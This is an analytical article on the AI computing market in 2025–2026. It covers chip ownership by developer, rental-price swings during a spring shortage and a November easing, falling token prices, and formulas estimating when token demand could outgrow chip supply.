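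Epoch AI suggested in May that the world's total AI computing power would again grow about 3× in 2026. It grew 2.6× in the year to mid-2026, but that year includes only the first half of 2026, and Rubin chips could still raise growth for the full calendar year. So far, companies have had more success increasing their spending than turning the extra money into working chips.

### Who uses the chips

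Five cloud companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Chip owners often rent their chips to others, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI also estimates how much computing the leading AI developers had for research, training and inference.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
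|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | 1.3–2.2 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | 1.0–2.5 million |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | 0.8–1.7 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | 0.6–1.6 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | 0.55–0.7 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million chips, or 38% to 51% of those then running. The rest served smaller AI companies, cloud customers running open-weight models, and systems that don't produce text. Meta and Google, for example, use many of their chips to choose which posts, videos and advertisements people see.

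A developer can get more computing for its customers by renting another company's spare chips, though this doesn't add to the world's stock. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's older Memphis data centre, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of what Anthropic had at the end of 2025. TechCentral mentions reports that Meta is also looking to sell access to computing it doesn't need.

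Developers can also move chips from research to inference. OpenAI divided its computing about evenly between the two in 2025, after giving research more in 2024. By Activant Capital's estimate, inference's share of AI computing across the industry doubled to about two thirds in roughly three years, which added about 26% a year to the computing available for it. If the total stock also grows 2.6× a year, the part used for inference grows about 3.3×. Inference's share can't keep rising this fast for long, because even if developers stopped all research and training, inference would gain only another 50%.

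Moving chips between companies has a limit too. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×. Epoch AI calculates that if the two companies together have 20% of the world's computing power, and their computing power quadruples every year while the world's total triples, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% after five. After that, they could keep growing 4× a year only if the whole industry did, and capital spending of about $1 trillion a year would have to more than double annually.

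Developers could run short of available chips much sooner. Cloud companies have committed much of the remaining capacity under long-term contracts, so a developer that wants it may have to pay the current user to give it up. American export controls also restrict the movement of advanced chips between the United States and China. About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Epoch AI.

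## Prices, rationing and outages as signs of shortage

Rents and usage limits are more direct evidence of unmet demand than token counts, because they change when customers want more than providers can supply. Rents for older chips are especially useful because they should fall every year as newer chips do the same work for less money. If the rent for an H100 bought in 2022 is rising in 2026, customers probably can't get enough newer chips.

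H100 rents fell for several years. Crosley (2025), in *GPU Cloud Prices Collapse*, reports a drop from $8 an hour to about $3 as more than 300 providers entered the market. An index from the data firm Silicon Data fell only from $3.06 in September 2024 to $2.36 in June 2025, so the $8 was probably an advertised price that few customers paid. AI use grew quickly throughout, so falling rents alone don't prove a glut.

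| Sign | In a shortage | In a glut |
|---|---|---|
| Rent for older chips | Rises or holds steady | Falls faster than new chips can explain |
| Chips for rent by the hour | Sold out | Idle |
| Contracts | Longer minimum terms, more money up front | Shorter terms, discounts |
| Capacity a renter doesn't need | Easy to sublet, even at a profit | Hard to sublet, even at a loss |
| Subscriptions | Tighter limits, closed sign-ups | Looser limits, free trials |

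Rents for AI chips vary by contract. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) explains that providers rarely change the hourly price of chips rented on demand, so the share of those chips in use is a better signal of shortage than their price. Most rentals by value are privately negotiated contracts of several months to five years. SemiAnalysis considers the price of one-year contracts the most sensitive sign of a tightening market.

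### The squeeze of spring 2026

The rent for an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis, which surveys more than 100 buyers and sellers each month. Hindustan Times reports a similar rise of about 30% between November and the end of April.

Rents for newer chips rose faster. Hindustan Times reports that one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $4.08 an hour to rent in April, up 48% from $2.75 two months earlier, according to an index from Ornn, a firm that tracks rental deals. The venture investor Tunguz used the same index and found that the rent for one Blackwell model, the B200, rose from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 in late April.

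Part of that jump was a rebound. Rents for the B200 and the H100 fell about 23% below their January level in the first quarter, according to iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). If $2.31 was the B200's lowest point, its January rent was about $3, and the rise from January to late April was about 65% instead of 114%.

Silicon Data's figures show a much smaller rise for the B200, from just under $5 in January to between $5.50 and $5.80 in the summer, according to Digital Citizen. The two firms' H100 indices also diverged in May. Ornn's jumped to about $3.20 and then fell to $2.63, while Silicon Data's rose gently to $2.64, according to *SDH100RT SDB200RT Silicon Index*, a guide that favours Silicon Data's method. Rents clearly rose in the spring, but the 48% increase is one firm's estimate for one part of the market.

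Contract terms also tightened. In late 2025 CoreWeave raised its prices by more than 20% and began asking smaller customers to commit for at least three years, up from one. SemiAnalysis looked for 64 H100 or H200 chips in early 2026 and found that half the providers it asked had none. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to come online before August or September. Some customers renewed H100 contracts at the rate they had agreed to two or three years earlier.

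Supply problems also contributed to the increase. Memory prices rose sharply in January, and server makers raised their prices by more than the extra cost of memory, so some rental companies delayed or abandoned new clusters.

AI companies also began rationing. In late March, Anthropic began limiting use at busy times, from 5 a.m. to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays, and one user reported reaching the limit in 45 minutes. According to the technology writer Alderson, that month the company also lowered the default effort setting of its Opus 4.6 model and temporarily removed three older models from Claude Code.

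Anthropic's service also became unreliable. Its API was available 98.95% of the time in the 90 days to 8 April, so it was down for about 23 hours. At the 99.99% availability that software companies typically promise, it would have been down for 13 minutes. In April outages averaged around half an hour a day, and the software company Retool switched its agent product from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's.

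OpenAI's closure of Sora and GitHub's pause on new subscriptions from 20 April were also rationing. OpenAI wanted Sora's computing partly for its coding and business products. Neither company could easily have raised prices instead, because AI developers were competing fiercely for users.

The clearest case of unmet demand involved Meta, which could afford to pay. In March Google told Meta that it could not supply all the Gemini capacity Meta wanted to buy, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens, according to AI Central's *Sold Out* (2026). A month later, Pichai told investors that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company could have met all demand, as Exame's *Google admite falta de capacidade* (2026) reports.

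### Higher rents through October

The shortage got worse over the summer. In July, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, raised the price of reserving its most powerful Nvidia chips by 20%, according to the business site ARPU. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reports that Nebius, another company that rents out AI chips, raised its on-demand prices from 1 October.

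| Nebius product | Old price per hour | New price per hour | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | $3.85 | $4.50 | 17% |
| H200 | $4.50 | $5.40 | 20% |
| B200 | $7.15 | $8.50 | 19% |
| B300 | $7.85 | $9.50 | 21% |
| Ordinary processor (CPU) core | $0.012 | $0.015 | 25% |
| Memory, per gigabyte | $0.0032 | $0.0045 | 41% |

By late October, rents had risen 160% since January for H200s, 120% for B200s and 35% for H100s, according to a16z's analysis of Ornn's data, reported in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. iXBT gives increases of 143%, 111% and 54%, but those figures may come from a16z's separate comparison of actual rents with normal depreciation. Both report that rents had risen even for the six-year-old A100.

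Customers who needed many chips quickly paid far more. Google rented 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month, or about $11.50 per chip per hour, roughly twice Silicon Data's summer rate for the B200. SemiAnalysis estimated in August that large blocks of computing available at short notice cost up to $50 billion a year per gigawatt, which it converts to about $12.50 per chip per hour. Google was also rationing its subscribers' use, replacing a cap on the number of prompts with limits that depend on the complexity of requests and the length of the conversation.

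Cloud providers' order backlogs, the value of signed contracts they haven't yet fulfilled, also grew. Google Cloud's roughly doubled to $462 billion in the first quarter and reached $514 billion in the second (Hsiao 2026, *Alphabet 2Q26*). But a backlog doesn't measure current shortage, because a five-year contract adds its full value on the day the customer signs, even if the provider delivers everything on time. Google expected to fulfil only about half of the $462 billion within two years.

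AWS has sold most of its large blocks of committed capacity through 2027, and customers have reserved part of 2028, according to InfoQ's *AWS Capacity Largely Sold out through 2027, with On-Demand Headroom Reserved* (2026). AWS holds some capacity back for customers who rent by the hour, but users still report trouble getting ordinary servers.

The shortage had also spread beyond AI chips to CPUs and memory. Agents rely heavily on CPUs to coordinate their work, and Morgan Stanley estimates that agent systems need one CPU for every AI chip, compared with one for every 12 in chatbot systems. Network World's *Dell’s $95B AI backlog shows the infrastructure crunch is far from over* reports that Dell had $95 billion of unfilled AI orders at the end of July, about twice its total revenue for the quarter. Dell's chief operating officer named memory as the main constraint. In October, Nebius raised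 its prices for AI chips, and raised them more steeply for CPUs and memory.

### The fall in rents in November

Signs of surplus appeared within weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* that SpaceX cut the rent on small clusters of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 H200s. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that SpaceX offered those chips to new tenants for early 2027 at around $5 an hour, below Ornn's market price of $6.53.

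Other sellers were in a similar position. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus. NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天*, which summarises that reporting, cites an executive who saw multi-year rents for some of the newest chips fall 30% to 40% in a few weeks. The head of Featherless AI got three- to five-year leases at up to 20% below October's average. At one trading event for chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy.

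Published measures of November rents appear to conflict.

| Measure | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|
| B200, monthly price, smaller cloud providers | October to November | +10.9% |
| H100, monthly price, smaller cloud providers | October to November | +6.7% |
| B200, Ornn | 8 to 24 November | −8.8% |
| B300, Ornn | Mid-October to late November | −24% |
| B300 and GB300 contracts, SemiAnalysis | October to November | −10% |

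The monthly prices come from EconoTimes' *Paid AI Model Use Climbed 79% as Average Prices Fell in November* (2026), and the SemiAnalysis figure comes from IBTimes UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*. The two B200 figures can both be right if the monthly figure is an average, because a rent that climbs through October, peaks in early November and then drops 9% can still average more in November than in October. Prices fell most for the B300 and GB300, the newest chips in the table, and many of those contracts had never dropped in price before.

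Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, replied to SemiAnalysis that rents were falling for blocks of fewer than about 5,000 chips but rising significantly for large blocks with fast connections. He also said SpaceX itself wanted to rent GB300s that were already running. SpaceX rents out large blocks, so it benefits if customers believe rents for them are rising. But its own price cut is consistent with Musk's claim, because it lowered the price of small clusters to roughly what Anthropic and Google were paying for large ones.

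Several things could have made chips available to rent at the same time. SpaceX has reason to rent out idle chips quickly, because its customers can leave at 90 days' notice once their initial terms end and it expects a large delivery of Nvidia's next generation of chips in 2027. A new American rule restricting Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres may also free some of those chips for American customers. Anthropic may have returned chips because it prefers newer hardware, not because it needs less computing overall. It has committed up to $120.5 billion to SpaceX through 2029.

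The shortage eased in November but did not end. In late November, B200 rents were still 48% higher than in late August, according to Parekh's account of Ornn's data. Even SpaceX's discounted H200s rented for about 60% more than H200s did in late April, when the rent was about $3.15 by Tunguz's figures. The Information's *AI Inference Startups Are Quietly Buying Their Own Chips* reports that start-ups that lease chips to run models for customers were having more trouble finding supply, and that some had begun buying their own. A glut would probably push rents for older chips back below their January level.

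### Cheaper tokens on more expensive chips

Customers were paying less for tokens throughout this period. Ramp, which provides corporate cards and tracks its customers' spending, found that the price they paid for a million tokens fell 41%, from $1.15 in March to $0.68 in early September (Roytburg, 2026, *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*). The price fell another 21% in October.

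Token prices have fallen, though a shortage would normally raise them. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian attributes the fall mostly to competition between the leading AI companies, according to IT Brew's *A survival guide for your AI bills*. In August SemiAnalysis estimated that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn more than $100 billion a year by selling tokens from a gigawatt of GB300 chips, while renting the chips at $3 an hour would cost only about $12 billion. These companies can therefore cut token prices sharply even while chips are scarce, so token prices are a weak guide to the supply of computing.

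Chip rents and token prices can move apart for only so long. At $10 to $12 an hour, the same gigawatt would cost $40 billion to $48 billion. Anthropic's token prices fell 49% between late August and late November. If SemiAnalysis's estimate was right, a similar cut would reduce revenue to about $51 billion unless each chip also produced more tokens, and a developer would earn little from renting extra chips at SpaceX's rates. Cheaper tokens may have helped to bring rents down in November even though usage was rising.

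Spending figures show whether customers are using enough extra tokens to make up for the lower price. Freedom Bunker's *First Jevons Broke, Now The Agents Are Missing* (2026) reports that token spending by Ramp's customers jumped 42% in July but grew only 1.5% across August and September and 1.65% in October. With prices down 21%, October's figure implies that these customers used about 29% more tokens than in September, which is still very fast growth. Spending picked up in mid-November, when one week was 12% above a month earlier.

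EconoTimes reports a similar pattern in paid token use more widely. Use rose 79% between October and November while the average price fell 39%, so spending grew only 8%. Part of the extra use went to cheap models from Tencent and DeepSeek, so demand for chips may have grown much more slowly than the token count.

### Orders for more than customers need

A shortage gives buyers reasons to order more chips than they need. A company that fears it won't get chips next year rents them now, and one that expects only half its order to arrive may order double. SemiAnalysis described this in the spring, when rental companies were buying hardware ahead of further price rises and customers with on-demand chips refused to give them up. Those decisions made chips scarcer for everyone else. On this view, hoarding caused much of the spring shortage, and the surplus in November appeared when the hoarders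 started to sell.

*Some AI Devs Are Realizing They Rented Way Too Much Compute* (McKay, 2026) cites brokers who say that some AI developers, including a well-known start-up with tens of millions of dollars in monthly revenue, are trying to resell excess computing capacity they rented. Precautionary renting continues in India, where customers are signing three-year contracts and ordering chips early to avoid price rises, an executive at the cloud provider Neysa says in Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. Neysa's customers also face price increases of 50% to 70% when they renew one-year H100 contracts.

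Chip rents can help rule out duplicate orders, but not hoarding. A company that places the same order with three suppliers inflates three backlogs, so Dell's and Google's backlogs could include duplicates. But the company won't pay rent on three sets of chips, so high rents show that someone was paying for each chip. A company that hoards chips also pays rent, however, and pushes the price up just as one with urgent work would.

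If hoarding had caused most of the increase, rents should fall towards their earlier level as the unused chips return to the market. By late November, rents had reversed only part of their autumn rise. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* cites a TechCrunch report that three index providers saw fairly stable rents, which suggests that some companies had too many chips while others had too few. But those indices mostly cover smaller cloud companies and wouldn't show spare capacity inside Amazon, Microsoft or Google.

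### Demand that depends on subsidies

Most of the rationing in spring 2026 affected subscribers. A subscriber pays nothing extra for one more request, so some will use agents for work worth less than it costs the provider. Anthropic's limits, GitHub's closed sign-ups and Google's new caps could all have been responses to prices that were too low, and charging for each token might have removed the excess demand. On 1 November, for example, Musk told users of SpaceX's agent service Grok Bot who had exhausted their weekly allowances early that running the service cost an unsustainable amount relative to revenue.

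Subsidised subscriptions explain less about the market as a whole. Metered use brought in $13.1 billion of Anthropic's $16.3 billion revenue in the first half of 2026, or about 80%. Its share of tokens could be much lower, because subscribers may get far more tokens per dollar. If they got five times as many, they would account for about 55% of the tokens. Outside subscriptions, though, Meta was offering to pay for Gemini capacity that Google couldn't supply, and customers renting H100s pay for each chip.

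Investors can subsidise rents too. Kharazian says that almost all the AI spending Ramp tracks comes from fast-growing, venture-backed technology companies, and OpenAI had an operating loss of about $13.5 billion in one quarter. If investors cut their funding, such companies would rent fewer chips even if people found AI just as useful. Anthropic is less exposed to this risk, because it lost only $567 million in the same quarter. High rents don't show how many customers could pay them out of their own profits.

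### Software faults and interested parties

Outages are the weakest of these signs because they can happen even when chips are idle. A company whose revenue triples in four months has to rebuild its software while people are using it, and mistakes can take the service offline. Anthropic was also gaining many users from ChatGPT, so Alderson considered whether a single surge had caused its troubles. But better software wouldn't have removed the need for limits at busy times, and Anthropic's decision to make its own model work less hard by default is hard to explain except as a way to save computing.

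Many chips that are busy on weekday mornings may get little customer use at the weekend. In the third quarter of 2026, Sunday accounted for only 6.3% of the tokens Ramp's business customers used each week, less than half of an even daily share. Providers can still use the idle chips for training or non-urgent work.

Nearly everyone who comments on scarcity has money at stake. Cloud companies want customers to sign early, and AI developers want investors to pay for more data centres. SemiAnalysis, which reported the spring shortage in most detail, also arranges some rentals, and Ornn creates financial products based on chip prices. On 20 October Musk told investors that every large cloud company was hounding SpaceX for computing, but Waters (2026) points out in *The Pump Before the Dump* that SpaceX cut its rental prices about five weeks later. Buyers have the opposite incentive, and the reports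 of the largest price falls in November came from companies that rent chips as customers.

Actions that companies take at their own expense are better evidence. Google paid a competitor $920 million a month for chips while already spending heavily on its own, and Anthropic made its most successful product worse to save computing. SpaceX's price cut and SemiAnalysis's report of falling contract prices should count equally as evidence against a shortage. SemiAnalysis had predicted in the spring that rents were more likely to keep rising, so its report went against its own forecast.

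## What follows when demand and supply compound at different rates

The growth of computing demand depends on four quantities:

computing demanded = users × requests per user × tokens per request × computing per token

Their growth factors multiply. If the first three each double in a year and the fourth doesn't change, demand grows eightfold.

OpenRouter's figures give a rough example. In the year to May 2026, its token volume grew about 15-fold and its number of developers grew 3.2-fold. If requests became 2.1 times as long, close to their average yearly growth in 2024 and 2025, then each developer also sent about 2.2 times as many requests.

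| Factor | Growth in the year |
|---|---|
| Developers | 3.2× |
| Requests per developer | 2.2× |
| Tokens per request | 2.1× |
| All tokens | 15× |

Three fairly ordinary growth rates can therefore produce a very high one. The table leaves out computing per token, which nobody has measured across the market. Total computing grew 7.5-fold if caching and more efficient models halved computing per token, or 16.5-fold if longer contexts raised it by a tenth.

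The factors also affect each other. New users are often light users, so a rush of them lowers the average number of requests per user. A forecast that multiplies growth in users by growth in use among early adopters will therefore be too high. The gap between light and heavy users is large and widening. *Elastic Expectations* (Flight, 2026), a note from the trading firm Citadel Securities, reports that companies at the 90th percentile of AI spending per employee spent 27 times as much as the median company in October 2023 and 54 times as much in July 2026.

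### Counting longer tasks twice

By some estimates, token volume and the length of tasks that agents can complete have each been growing roughly 10× a year. Multiplying the two rates to get 100× annual growth in demand would double-count, because token totals already include the tokens that agents use on long tasks.

Suppose agents complete 100 one-hour tasks a day, using a million tokens on each, for a total of 100 million. A year later they complete 200 five-hour tasks a day, using 5 million tokens on each, for a total of 1 billion. This tenfold growth already includes the twofold rise in the number of tasks and the fivefold rise in their length, so multiplying it by five again to get 50-fold growth would count the rise in length twice.

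Task length belongs in the calculation only if the calculation starts from a number of users or tasks. Even then, the time horizon is the wrong measure, because it is the length of task that agents can complete half the time, not the average length of the tasks people give them.

Token totals don't measure the extra computing that each token takes in a long context. By Epoch AI's figures, the computing required without caching would grow about 25-fold if total tokens grew tenfold and requests lengthened from 25,000 to 128,000 input tokens.

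Efficiency gains are just as easy to count twice. If a method halves the computing needed per token, a forecast can either halve the computing that users need or double the tokens that chips can supply, but not both.

### When demand passes supply

Let D be the number of tokens that users want per second and S the number that chips could produce. If D is multiplied by gD each year and S by gS, the two are equal after t years when

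D × gD^t = S × gS^t

Dividing and taking logarithms gives

t = ln(S/D) / ln(gD/gS)

The top of the fraction is supply's head start, and the bottom is the speed at which demand catches up.

For requests with 25,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia's newest chips could produce 6 billion output tokens a second. Its two estimates of what the world's programmers might want, 0.2 billion and 4 billion output tokens a second, use the same ratio of input to output, so the formula can be used to compare demand with supply. The table gives the time until demand passes supply.

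| Demand growth | Supply growth | Starting from 0.2 billion | Starting from 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 3.4× a year | 3.2 years | 0.4 years |
| 5× a year | 3.4× a year | 8.8 years | 1.1 years |
| 10× a year | 2.5× a year | 2.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 5× a year | 2.5× a year | 4.9 years | 0.6 years |
| 4× a year | 2.5× a year | 7.2 years | 0.9 years |

The top row uses Epoch AI's growth rates from May 2026. The 2.5× is Epoch AI's later estimate for quarterly chip sales, and the 4× is roughly the recent growth in Google's tokens. If demand grew more slowly than supply, it would never catch up.

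The estimated time until demand overtakes supply ranges from under four months to nearly nine years, mainly because the two demand estimates differ 20-fold. Errors in the starting figures also matter more when the growth rates are close. If supply grows 3.4× a year, halving the estimate of starting supply brings the crossing forward by about 8 months when demand grows 10× a year, and by 22 months when demand grows 5× a year.

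The starting figures also have different dates. The supply estimate counts chips sold by the end of 2025, but the reports about Meta and Apple behind the demand estimates appeared in the spring of 2026. If both figures are dated to the end of 2025, the high-demand crossing falls in the middle of May 2026, the month in which Epoch AI published its analysis. But if demand was 4 billion in late May, five months later, supply had by then grown to about 10 billion, and the crossing moves back by almost eleven months, to the spring of 2027.

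Other errors in the supply figure partly cancel. Excluding chips that are idle or used for training cuts the 6 billion to roughly 2 billion. But the newest Nvidia chips made up only about 40% of the world's AI arithmetic capacity, so adding the rest brings the total back to about 5 billion if those chips produce as many tokens per unit of capacity. Older chips probably produce somewhat fewer. The size of the models matters more. If the average token that programmers want takes four times as much computing as one from Kimi K2.6, the model Epoch AI assumed, the crossing in the top row comes 15 months earlier.

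The formula also doesn't show when customers will first run into limits, because it compares averages over the whole day and the whole industry. Anthropic was already rationing use in March 2026, even though, on the low estimate of demand, the world could have produced at least 30 times as many tokens as programmers wanted. If demand at the busiest hour is twice the average, a provider runs short when average demand reaches half its capacity. Anthropic also can't use Google's or Meta's spare chips unless those companies agree to rent them out.

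### The efficiency needed to keep up

Demand can grow faster than supply without causing a shortage if the computing needed per token falls fast enough. To break even, it must fall each year by a factor of gD/gS, where gD and gS are the annual growth factors of demand and supply. If demand grows 10× a year and supply 3.4×, computing per token must fall 2.9-fold a year, or halve about every 8 months.

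| Demand growth | Needed if supply grows 3.4× | Needed if supply grows 2.5× |
|---|---|---|
| 10× a year | 2.9-fold a year | 4-fold a year |
| 5× a year | 1.5-fold a year | 2-fold a year |

Umans AI's *The token gap* (2026) does the same division with demand growth of 7× to 30× a year and finds that chips must deliver 2 to 9 times as many tokens each year. Umans AI sells efficient inference, so it benefits from a large figure. The top of the range also depends on OpenRouter's exceptional growth.

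The best estimate of the measured gain from better algorithms is about threefold a year, almost exactly the break-even rate in the top left of the table. The difference between the two rates is smaller than the errors in the estimates, so it is unclear whether efficiency can close the gap. Customers also use part of the gain to run larger models and longer reasoning, so computing per token falls by less than threefold a year.

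Tokens served have already grown far faster than the supply of chips. Google's monthly total rose 330-fold between the spring of 2024 and May 2026, while the world's stock of AI computing power grew roughly 11-fold. If Google's own stock grew at the world's rate, it was getting about 30 times as many tokens from each unit of computing power. Threefold annual gains from algorithms would account for a factor of 9 over two years. If inference's share of Google's computing rose as fast as Activant Capital estimates for the industry, that adds a factor of 1.6. The remaining factor of 2 could easily have come from caching, from chips that had been idle, and from small models writing search summaries. Nobody outside Google can check this breakdown, but none of its numbers is implausible.

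Some of these sources will run out, since a company can put an idle chip to work, or move one from training to inference, only once.

The share of input tokens read from a cache may rise further. Umans AI describes one customer who used nearly 11 billion tokens on one day in June 2026, 99% of them from the cache. If the cached share of input rises from 85% to 99%, the number of tokens needing full processing falls 15-fold. Chip time falls by much less, because reading the stored text still takes time.

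On OpenRouter, most of the move to cheaper models has already happened. In *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?*, Selland (2026) collected about six weeks of OpenRouter usage data from early August and found that about 80% of tokens went to models priced under $1 per million input tokens, while 3.3% went to models priced at $5 or more. Businesses that buy directly may have more room to economise. Ramp's economist, Ara Kharazian, told IT Brew that the company's customers are still buying the best models because those are becoming so cheap. Ramp itself doesn't let its staff use them for some routine overnight jobs.

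Switching to open-weight models can save a lot of money. Demirer and colleagues found in December 2025 that they cost about 90% less than closed models with similar test scores. Part of that difference is profit margin, so the saving in computing is probably smaller.

### How a higher price closes a gap

Suppose demand and supply are equal at a price of $1 per million tokens. A year later, users would want ten times as many tokens at that price, but chips can produce only 3.4 times as many. Users want 2.9 times what is available. If efficiency doesn't change and sellers are free to charge more, the price rises until demand fits, by a factor of

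(gD/gS)^(1/e)

where e is the size of the price elasticity. With the −1.11 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for sellers of the same model, the price rises to $2.64. Lisk estimated an average elasticity of −0.78 for products on OpenRouter, and with that figure the price rises to $3.99.

Even $3.99 may be too low, because both estimates include customers who switch to a cheaper seller or model, and nobody can do that when every price rises at once. With an elasticity of −0.5, the price would reach $8.65.

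By then users have stopped doing work that was worth doing at $1. A second year at the same growth rates would multiply the price again, to $7 if the elasticity is −1.11 or $16 if it is −0.78.

Phillips reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (2026) that chip rental prices rose in 2026 but token prices did not, although commentators treat both as measures of AI demand.

Long-term rents indicate how scarce buyers expected chips to be. In mid-July, according to Flight, renting an H100 cost about 13% more at the going rate than on a 36-month contract, and renting the newer B200 cost about 8% more. Buyers who believed that demand would outgrow supply almost threefold every year should have bid three-year rents well above the going rate. But a chip that will be three years older when the contract ends should rent for much less, and the 8% gap is small for that much aging.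 The buyers seem to have expected chips to stay fairly scarce, but not to become several times scarcer each year.

### When cheaper tokens increase computing use

Efficiency closes a gap between demand and supply only if users don't increase their token use enough to cancel the saving. Suppose a provider learns to produce each token with half the computing and halves the price per token. If the price elasticity of demand has size e, users buy 2^e times as many tokens, and total computing changes by a factor of 2^(e − 1).

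| Elasticity | Tokens after the price halves | Computing used |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.4× | 0.7× |
| −1 | 2× | 1× |
| −1.5 | 2.8× | 1.4× |

When a price cut comes from greater efficiency, computing use rises only if the elasticity is more negative than −1, the condition for the Jevons paradox. If a company instead cuts its price by accepting a lower margin, each token takes as much computing as before, so any increase in tokens raises total computing use. The price war between OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have added to the load on chips even if customers responded weakly.

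EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) compares the weeks of 5 January and 16 November. The average price fell 83% and spending rose 7.6-fold. Attributing all the extra tokens to the lower price gives a price elasticity of demand of about −2.1. This may overstate how responsive demand is to price, because models also improved during those ten months and OpenRouter gained customers.

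Assuming a price elasticity lets us roughly separate the effect of the lower price from everything else. If the elasticity was −1.11, the lower price explains a sevenfold rise in tokens, and everything else explains a rise of a little over sixfold, or about 8× a year. If it was −0.78, everything else explains an 11-fold rise, or about 16× a year. These annual rates estimate growth in demand at a constant price, which the crossing formula requires. However, they cover only OpenRouter, which has grown faster than the market. Much of the fall in the average price also came from caching and from customers choosing cheaper models, so the price of the same service fell by less than 83%.

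Over shorter periods, the evidence on how demand responds to falling prices changed within months. Flight calculates that token prices fell 40% between the end of June and mid-August, while AI spending per employee rose 49% in July among the top 1% of Ramp's customers and 9% at the median. He took this as tentative evidence that demand is highly elastic. Spending barely grew in August and September. Kharazian told Axios that by November the heaviest users were slowing their spending the most, according to the Greek newspaper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος (2026). Ramp's co-founder Eric Glyman said the Jevons paradox "broke" over two months, according to Freedom Bunker. On OpenRouter, the ratio that EconoTimes calls elasticity fell from 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, and in the latest four-week comparison tokens rose 39% while spending was flat.

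Demand for chips may have grown even though spending was flat. If the price cuts came out of sellers' margins, 39% more tokens took up to 39% more computing.

One widely repeated piece of evidence for the paradox may come from misreading an index. Fortune (2026) reported in June that spending on language models had doubled since late 2025, citing Silicon Data's Token Expenditure Index. Flight uses what appears to be the same index as a measure of the average price per token. If he is right, the rise means that customers were choosing more expensive tokens, and the index doesn't measure their total spending.

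The response to price is probably stronger over several years. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that lower prices make new kinds of work worthwhile, so a system can become more efficient and still be congested. Product launches give this some support. Demirer and colleagues found that total use on OpenRouter seemed to grow when Google released its cheap Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. By contrast, Anthropic's higher-end Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released the same month, took its users almost one for one from the previous version. According to Mint, Indian start-ups report the same effect of lower prices, with monthly computing bills rising even though each token costs less.

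### Three more years at the same rates

If demand keeps growing 10× a year and supply 3.4×, after three years demand will have grown 1,000-fold and supply 39-fold, a 25-fold gap. Usage data can't show this gap, because users can only consume tokens that chips have produced.

If efficiency improved 2.9-fold every year, tokens served could still grow 1,000-fold, but supply would keep up with demand. If efficiency improved more slowly, usage would also grow more slowly, and the unmet demand would lead to higher prices, waiting or abandoned work. A chart by Umans AI shows demand growing 2,300-fold by May 2027 and chip supply growing 39-fold. The demand line appears to follow Google's token counts, which rose 330-fold by May 2026, and then extend them another sevenfold. If so, most of the divergence on the chart had already happened by May 2026, and Google had served all the tokens counted up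 to then.

At present prices, buyers would run out of money long before demand reached 1,000 times its present level. Azeem Azhar, the founder of Exponential View, put the world's spending on AI at an annual rate of $175 billion in June 2026, in an interview published as excessreturnspod's *Full Transcript*. A thousand times that is $175 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. If prices fell in line with break-even efficiency, spending would still reach about $7 trillion, around 6% of world output.

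Azhar also said that spending over the previous twelve months was $110 billion. If spending rose steadily, the two figures imply growth of about 3× a year, close to the growth of computing supply and far below 10×. His total includes what AI companies spend on training, so it doesn't measure use alone, but it suggests that customers' budgets have been growing at about a rate the chip industry can match.

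The number of users can't keep multiplying for long either. OpenAI serves 1.2 billion people a week, so its user base could grow only about sevenfold before it included everyone on Earth. In a US Census Bureau survey covering November 2025 to January 2026, 18% of firms used AI, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Those firms had 32% of employees, so by that measure adoption could grow only about threefold. Most of any 1,000-fold rise would therefore have to come from heavier use. Heavier use is possible, since 57% of the firms using AI did so in three or fewer business functions, such as sales.

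Even so, the amounts become very large. A thousand times the low estimate of programmers' demand is 200 billion output tokens a second, or 24 for every person alive. An agent writes around 35 tokens a second, so this would keep one agent per person writing for about 70% of each 24-hour day.

People can't supervise that much work. Ramp's business customers used only 6.3% of their tokens on Sundays in the third quarter of 2026, down from 9.8% in late 2025 and about the same as Sunday's share of card payments. Ramp's economists concluded that employees still start and supervise most AI use during working hours. The share might also have fallen because more ordinary offices began using AI, which would hide some growth in unattended agents. If companies come to trust agents to work all weekend, the limit on human supervision will matter much less.

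Demand growth will probably slow in steps as it meets such limits. If demand grew 10× in the first year, 5× in the second and 3× in the third, it would rise 150-fold and outgrow supply by a factor of about 4 instead of 25. Efficiency gains of 1.6-fold a year would close that gap.

### Epoch AI's forecast of a compute crunch

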